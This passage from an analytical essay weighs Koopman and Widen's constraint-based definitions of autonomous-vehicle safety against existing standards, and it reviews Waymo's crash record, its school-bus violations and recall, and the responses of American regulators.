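The list is more concrete than the 2024 definitions, but it raises specific difficulties. A fleet can drive further in a week than a person does in a lifetime, and all its cars in effect have the same driver. Koopman admits that it is hard to say how many violations should lead to that driver losing its licence. The eighth constraint also makes a company responsible for things outside its control, such as a city's decision to cut bus services. A reader commented on the essay that some extra journeys are worth a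 little extra risk, arguing that hardly anyone would accept a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles per hour on interstate highways, even though it would prevent crashes.

Equity is less prominent than it was in 2024. After his list of eight, Koopman mentions service for people with impaired mobility, along with passenger comfort and profit, as something to consider for practical success. He does not explicitly mention testing in poor districts, although the ban on risk transfer could cover it if residents count as an identifiable group.

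Satisficing also gives a company little reason to improve once it has met every threshold. Koopman makes the same criticism of AUR. The British defence standard discussed in the 2024 paper's appendix instead requires engineers to keep reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen say this principle may be too strict or too lax for new technology, since there may be no practicable way to make an immature system acceptable. Stakeholders could get some of the principle's benefit by tightening the thresholds as the technology matures.

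### Who sets the limits, and what happens when they conflict?

The definitions leave it to stakeholders to set the limits. In slides for a talk, Koopman (2024) listed the car and insurance industries, regulators, legislators, road users and consumer advocates. These groups want different things, and neither the slides nor the paper describes a procedure for settling on one figure. Koopman and Widen say only that their definition "implicitly requires" someone to identify the stakeholders. In practice, whoever writes the safety case would identify them. This is usually the manufacturer, so a careless company could leave out the fire department, just as it could under UL 4600.

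Other rules do specify who decides what risk is acceptable. The American military standard in the paper's appendix gives the decision to a designated risk acceptance authority. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, as Nolte and colleagues report, the Secretary of State sets out the principles that determine what is acceptably safe. Under European law, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for its own system. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) describe a method for making such judgements explicit. They say that defining the criteria takes negotiation "on a societal level", and leave that task outside their work. The British arrangement fits Koopman and Widen's proposal best, because a minister is accountable to pedestrians as well as to passengers.

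Some thresholds could come from existing rules for people. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, point to a British police list of careless driving, which includes needless braking and misusing lanes to get ahead of others. But constraints drawn from such rules will sometimes conflict. For example, a car may have to break a traffic rule to let an ambulance through. Koopman handles this by writing an exception into the road-rules constraint, which is sensible, but somebody still has to weigh obedience against the patient's life. Stakeholders do that when they write the rule, where the public can see it, whereas with a single weighted score an engineer would do it by choosing the weights.

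If the constraints conflict and nobody adds an exception, no design passes and no AV may operate. Every stakeholder with a constraint in effect has a veto. This could lead to more deaths, especially when a design only narrowly violates a constraint. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, including 7,500 pedestrians, and two fleets could replace them. Fleet A would kill 20,000 people, including 7,600 pedestrians, and Fleet B would kill 39,000, including 7,400 pedestrians. A strict ban on extra pedestrian deaths would reject A and accept B, even though B would kill 19,000 more people a year in total and only 200 fewer pedestrians.

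Koopman's own example is far more extreme. He imagines AVs that cut road deaths to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding AV that ran a red light. He argues that milder cases differ only in degree. That is true, but with a threshold, a small difference in degree can decide whether a fleet is acceptable. His wording reduces the problem, since a rise of 100 pedestrian deaths might not be "substantive", but any limit will have a fleet like A just beyond it. Stakeholders could allow a small breach for a fixed time if it saved many lives, and the 2024 definition of a safety constraint would permit a limit written that way. Koopman's 2026 rule that no safety gain can justify a breach elsewhere makes such an exception hard to defend once the limits are set.

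### Did the old words need replacing?

Nolte and colleagues agree with much of Koopman and Widen's criticism of current safety definitions but think existing terms could have addressed the problems. The risk-management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broad enough to cover almost anything. ISO's guide for writing safety standards already counts damage to property and the environment as harm. In their view, adding "loss" mainly moves the complexity from one term to another, and describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself.

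They would still define risk as the probability and severity of harm, but widen harm to mean the violation of stakeholders' values. Values are the standards by which people judge and act, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or legality, and people rank some above others. Under this definition, a rolling stop causes harm because it violates legality, even if nobody is nearby. Delaying a fire engine harms the wellbeing of the people waiting for it.

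This is tidier and explains why an outcome matters, but it is harder to check. An investigator can establish that a fire engine stood still for four minutes, but must know whose values count before saying which value this violated and how badly. Nolte and colleagues also treat "negative societal externalities" largely as signs that people reject the technology. Blocking a fire engine burdens other people whether or not anyone complains, so the two sides are partly talking about different things here.

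They disagree more deeply about trade-offs. Nolte and colleagues want developers to balance values and record their reasons. A very cautious AV protects wellbeing but reduces mobility, so someone has to choose its speed. *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, from the same research group in Braunschweig, keeps AUR as the overall claim of a safety case and places stakeholders' own thresholds beneath it. That comes close to a set of constraints that is still called AUR, which supports the view that the old terms can work if people are willing to use them this way.

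Koopman and Widen reply that a company that treats a standard as a box to tick has an incentive to choose the cheapest reading, and commentary will not persuade it to choose a broader one. ISO 31000's breadth does not help someone complying with ISO 26262, where harm means injury to people. Salem and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the review by Nolte and colleagues, agree that the car standards focus on physical injury while some stakeholders also care about property. Koopman and Widen's reply is a good argument for changing the text of ISO 26262, but it rests on incentives, and they give no example of a company that exploited the wording.

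The same incentive would apply to Koopman and Widen's definitions. "Importance to stakeholders" is at least as open to interpretation as "unreasonable", and their notes allow some kinds of loss to have very low severity in some fields. A company looking for an easy way to comply could list the fire department as a stakeholder and rate its delays as unimportant. An assessor could at least see that rating and challenge it, whereas ISO 26262 doesn't require the company to record the delay at all.

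### Have the standards changed?

Koopman and Widen hoped to see their terms adopted in UL 4600 more than in any other standard. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition in March 2023, eighteen months before their September 2024 paper. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's shop still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

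The November 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083 still defined safety as the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR) and harm as injury to people, and it still limited a safety case to "a given environment". The draft came only two months after the SafeComp paper, too soon to count as a considered rejection of the paper's definitions. The final version, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), appeared the following April. Its example methods for setting acceptance criteria include AUR and a "quantitative risk balance", each of which Koopman and Widen would reduce to a single constraint. It also covers some of their practical concerns, including instructions to first responders and monitoring after launch.

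*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) adopts the view that engineers manage risk by enforcing constraints, and extends it to any complex system, autonomous or not. Koopman (2025) was still presenting the 2024 definitions of loss and risk in his talks.

The closest match in law is the British Act. It defines travelling "safely" and travelling "legally" separately, and an AV travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An AV with an excellent crash record could therefore pass on safety and fail on legality, much as Koopman and Widen would want. The Act became law in May 2024, four months before they published their definitions.

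## What does the record of robotaxis on the road show?

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, and Waymo's rates are much lower. During part of the same period, the cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, carried out the main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with the crash reports that AV companies must send to the federal regulator, NHTSA. These reports are hard to compare with police records because companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported.

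After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped those that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read the narrative of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

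The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate against the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
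| All | 64 | 68% lower | 75% to 60% lower |
| Waymo hits the car ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 98% to 63% lower |
| Another car hits the Waymo from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Koopman and Widen imagined robotaxis that other drivers rear-end twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The third row is evidence against this for Waymo. Waymo's advantage in that row could be due to chance, but a doubled rate lies far outside the interval. The last two rows include too few crashes to show anything about pedestrians or cyclists.

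Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own count had about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 68.

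### Who gets hurt

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Injury crashes of all kinds were 82% lower. Waymo also gives separate figures for people outside cars:

| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
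|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These figures are the most direct test so far of risk transfer, and Waymo passes it for all three groups. Pedestrians benefited more than road users in general, whereas in Koopman and Widen's hypothetical, pedestrian deaths double. But the groups are so broad that road workers and children stepping off school buses both count as pedestrians, and Waymo gives no separate rate for either.

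Waymo's analysis and the institute's study found similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, using very different human baselines. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute puts it at 1.49. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for crashes that people never report. The institute used whole urban areas and, instead of adding unreported human crashes, left out AV crashes too minor for a police report. Because the two methods gave similar results, it is unlikely that either choice of baseline produced the whole reduction.

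When Waymo compares its crashes with police records, it leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not include untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes crashes in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else.

Much less is known about deaths. The institute's data contain none, but they end in December 2024. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Slotkin counted two deaths by July 2026. At the average American rate, there would have been three or four over Waymo's mileage. That difference is too small to mean much, even if the national average were a fair benchmark. The Waymo was reportedly not at fault in either crash, but Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that "no at-fault fatal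 crashes" is a different claim from "no fatal crashes".

### Koopman's doubts about the averages

In autumn 2026 Koopman listed reasons to distrust headlines that call AVs safer than people. They apply unevenly to the institute's study:

| Koopman's objection | Does it apply to the institute's study? |
|---|---|
| Companies keep changing the software | Yes. The study pools all versions from 2021 to 2024. |
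| Remote staff help the cars | Yes. The crash rate reflects the computer driver and the staff together. |
| Empty cars have nobody inside to injure | Yes for injuries, since 31 of the 64 cars were empty. The 68% figure also counts crashes that only damaged property. |
| Companies report selectively | Partly. Crash reports are compulsory, but companies redact them, and Waymo supplies its own mileage. |
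| Human baselines are weak, especially from the pandemic | Partly. Leaving out 2021 did not change the conclusions, but the baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. |
| Cars that stop or brake suddenly endanger others | Partly. The study counts cars that run into a Waymo, but not fire engines stuck behind one. |
| Past results may not hold in new cities or much larger fleets | Yes. Teoh and colleagues give a similar warning about new locations. |
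| Deaths are too rare to measure yet | Yes. |

Waymo has a good answer to the objection about empty cars, because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and they did so 95% less often than those in human-driven cars. None of the other objections looks large enough to cancel a 68% difference in crashes. But the objection about software limits what we can infer from that figure about the cars now on the road, as a release in August 2025 showed.

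### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

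The feature resembles the rule that Koopman and Widen suggested for fire engines. Here, a sensible rule about keeping out of the way overrode a more important one about staying still. The case supports their demand for behavioural rules, but it also shows that a company has to rank the rules correctly and test them together.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, had recorded 19 violations that school year. In one, the car paused, then drove on while a student was crossing. According to *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics), the district's lawyer complained that five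 of the violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, but The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three more incidents after 17 November.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual student pickup and drop-off times. The district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, said that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating". On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

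On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car had stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

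The board is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, but it can only recommend changes. Its latest public account, dated 3 March 2026, does not yet give a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car gets a citation only if somebody catches the violation, and many school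 buses have no cameras.

There are no reports of injuries from these violations. Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour behind the recall had caused no collisions, and the January incident did not cause one either.

Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars may be ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. About 200 Waymos in Austin had committed 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, compared with his estimate of about 1 for every 100 human drivers. This probably exaggerates the gap, since a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and meets more buses. His point about repeat offenders is stronger. About 98% of the people ticketed for this offence in Austin in the autumn semester did not receive a second ticket, while Waymo's computer driver kept committing it for months.

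This is the clearest real case of what Koopman and Widen had warned about. In Austin, the same computer driver had an excellent injury record and repeatedly broke a law that protects children. Waymo responded to one violation by saying its cars had 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but encounters with stopped school buses are too rare to affect that figure much.

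One of Koopman's readers asked whether fewer deaths overall might be worth some failures in rare situations. Koopman replied with his usual prediction that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, which doesn't answer the moral question. The reader's point has some force here because, by Waymo's Austin figures, pausing the service would have led to about 2.7 more injury crashes for every million miles that people drove in place of its cars. But Waymo had other options. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers in the cars, avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Any of these could have protected the children while keeping most of the safety benefit.

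### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the safety board each opened an investigation, separate from their work on the school buses. The cars in Austin broke a clear rule but hit nobody, whereas the Santa Monica collision alone does not show that the car broke a rule or drove badly. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. By that standard, the question is whether such a driver would have been going slowly enough near a school to stop in time.

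### Does Waymo rely on net risk alone?

Yoshida and Koopman accuse the AV industry of insisting that fewer collisions are the only measure of safety that matters. This is unfair to Waymo, judging by its written policy. The company says its crash statistics do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It says it decides this before each release, using a safety case whose main goal is absence of unreasonable risk (AUR). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described a similar process in 2020. The twelve release criteria that Waymo published in 2025 also concern AUR.

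Waymo's stated policy overlaps with several of the constraints that Koopman listed in 2026. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers, as positive risk balance (PRB) requires, and looks for unreasonable risks hazard by hazard. When it tests collision avoidance, it also compares the cars with a stricter benchmark, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. The overlap is weaker for risk transfer and traffic law. On its safety page, Waymo gives results for pedestrians and cyclists but no limit that a release must meet for each group. It also says there that the cars are designed to follow speed limits, but gives no maximum rate of violations. The page doesn't show whether the August release passed a test on school buses or was never given one.

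In public, Waymo relies much more heavily on the totals. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company cited its pedestrian record even while announcing the recall. Waymo's internal Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses but then decided on a recall, so the comparison with human drivers was evidently not the only consideration.

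### What the recall shows about American regulators

NHTSA treated the school-bus behaviour as a defect in its own right, like Tesla's rolling stops, and did not require an injury before acting. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. She did not ask about its overall crash rate.

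The case also shows a weakness in that approach. The recall report described the defect by its cause, a conflict between priorities in particular software versions. The software fix did not address mistakes by remote assistants, and in January one such mistake led to the same dangerous behaviour. A safety constraint requiring Waymo's cars to stay stopped for school buses would cover both causes.

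Waymo had finished installing the fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the recall changed nothing on the road. Almost eleven months later, NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Meanwhile, Waymo decided for itself whether to keep driving near school buses. Koopman wants federal standards to include tests for school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He also wants states to consider something like licence points for computer drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop or restrict its service.
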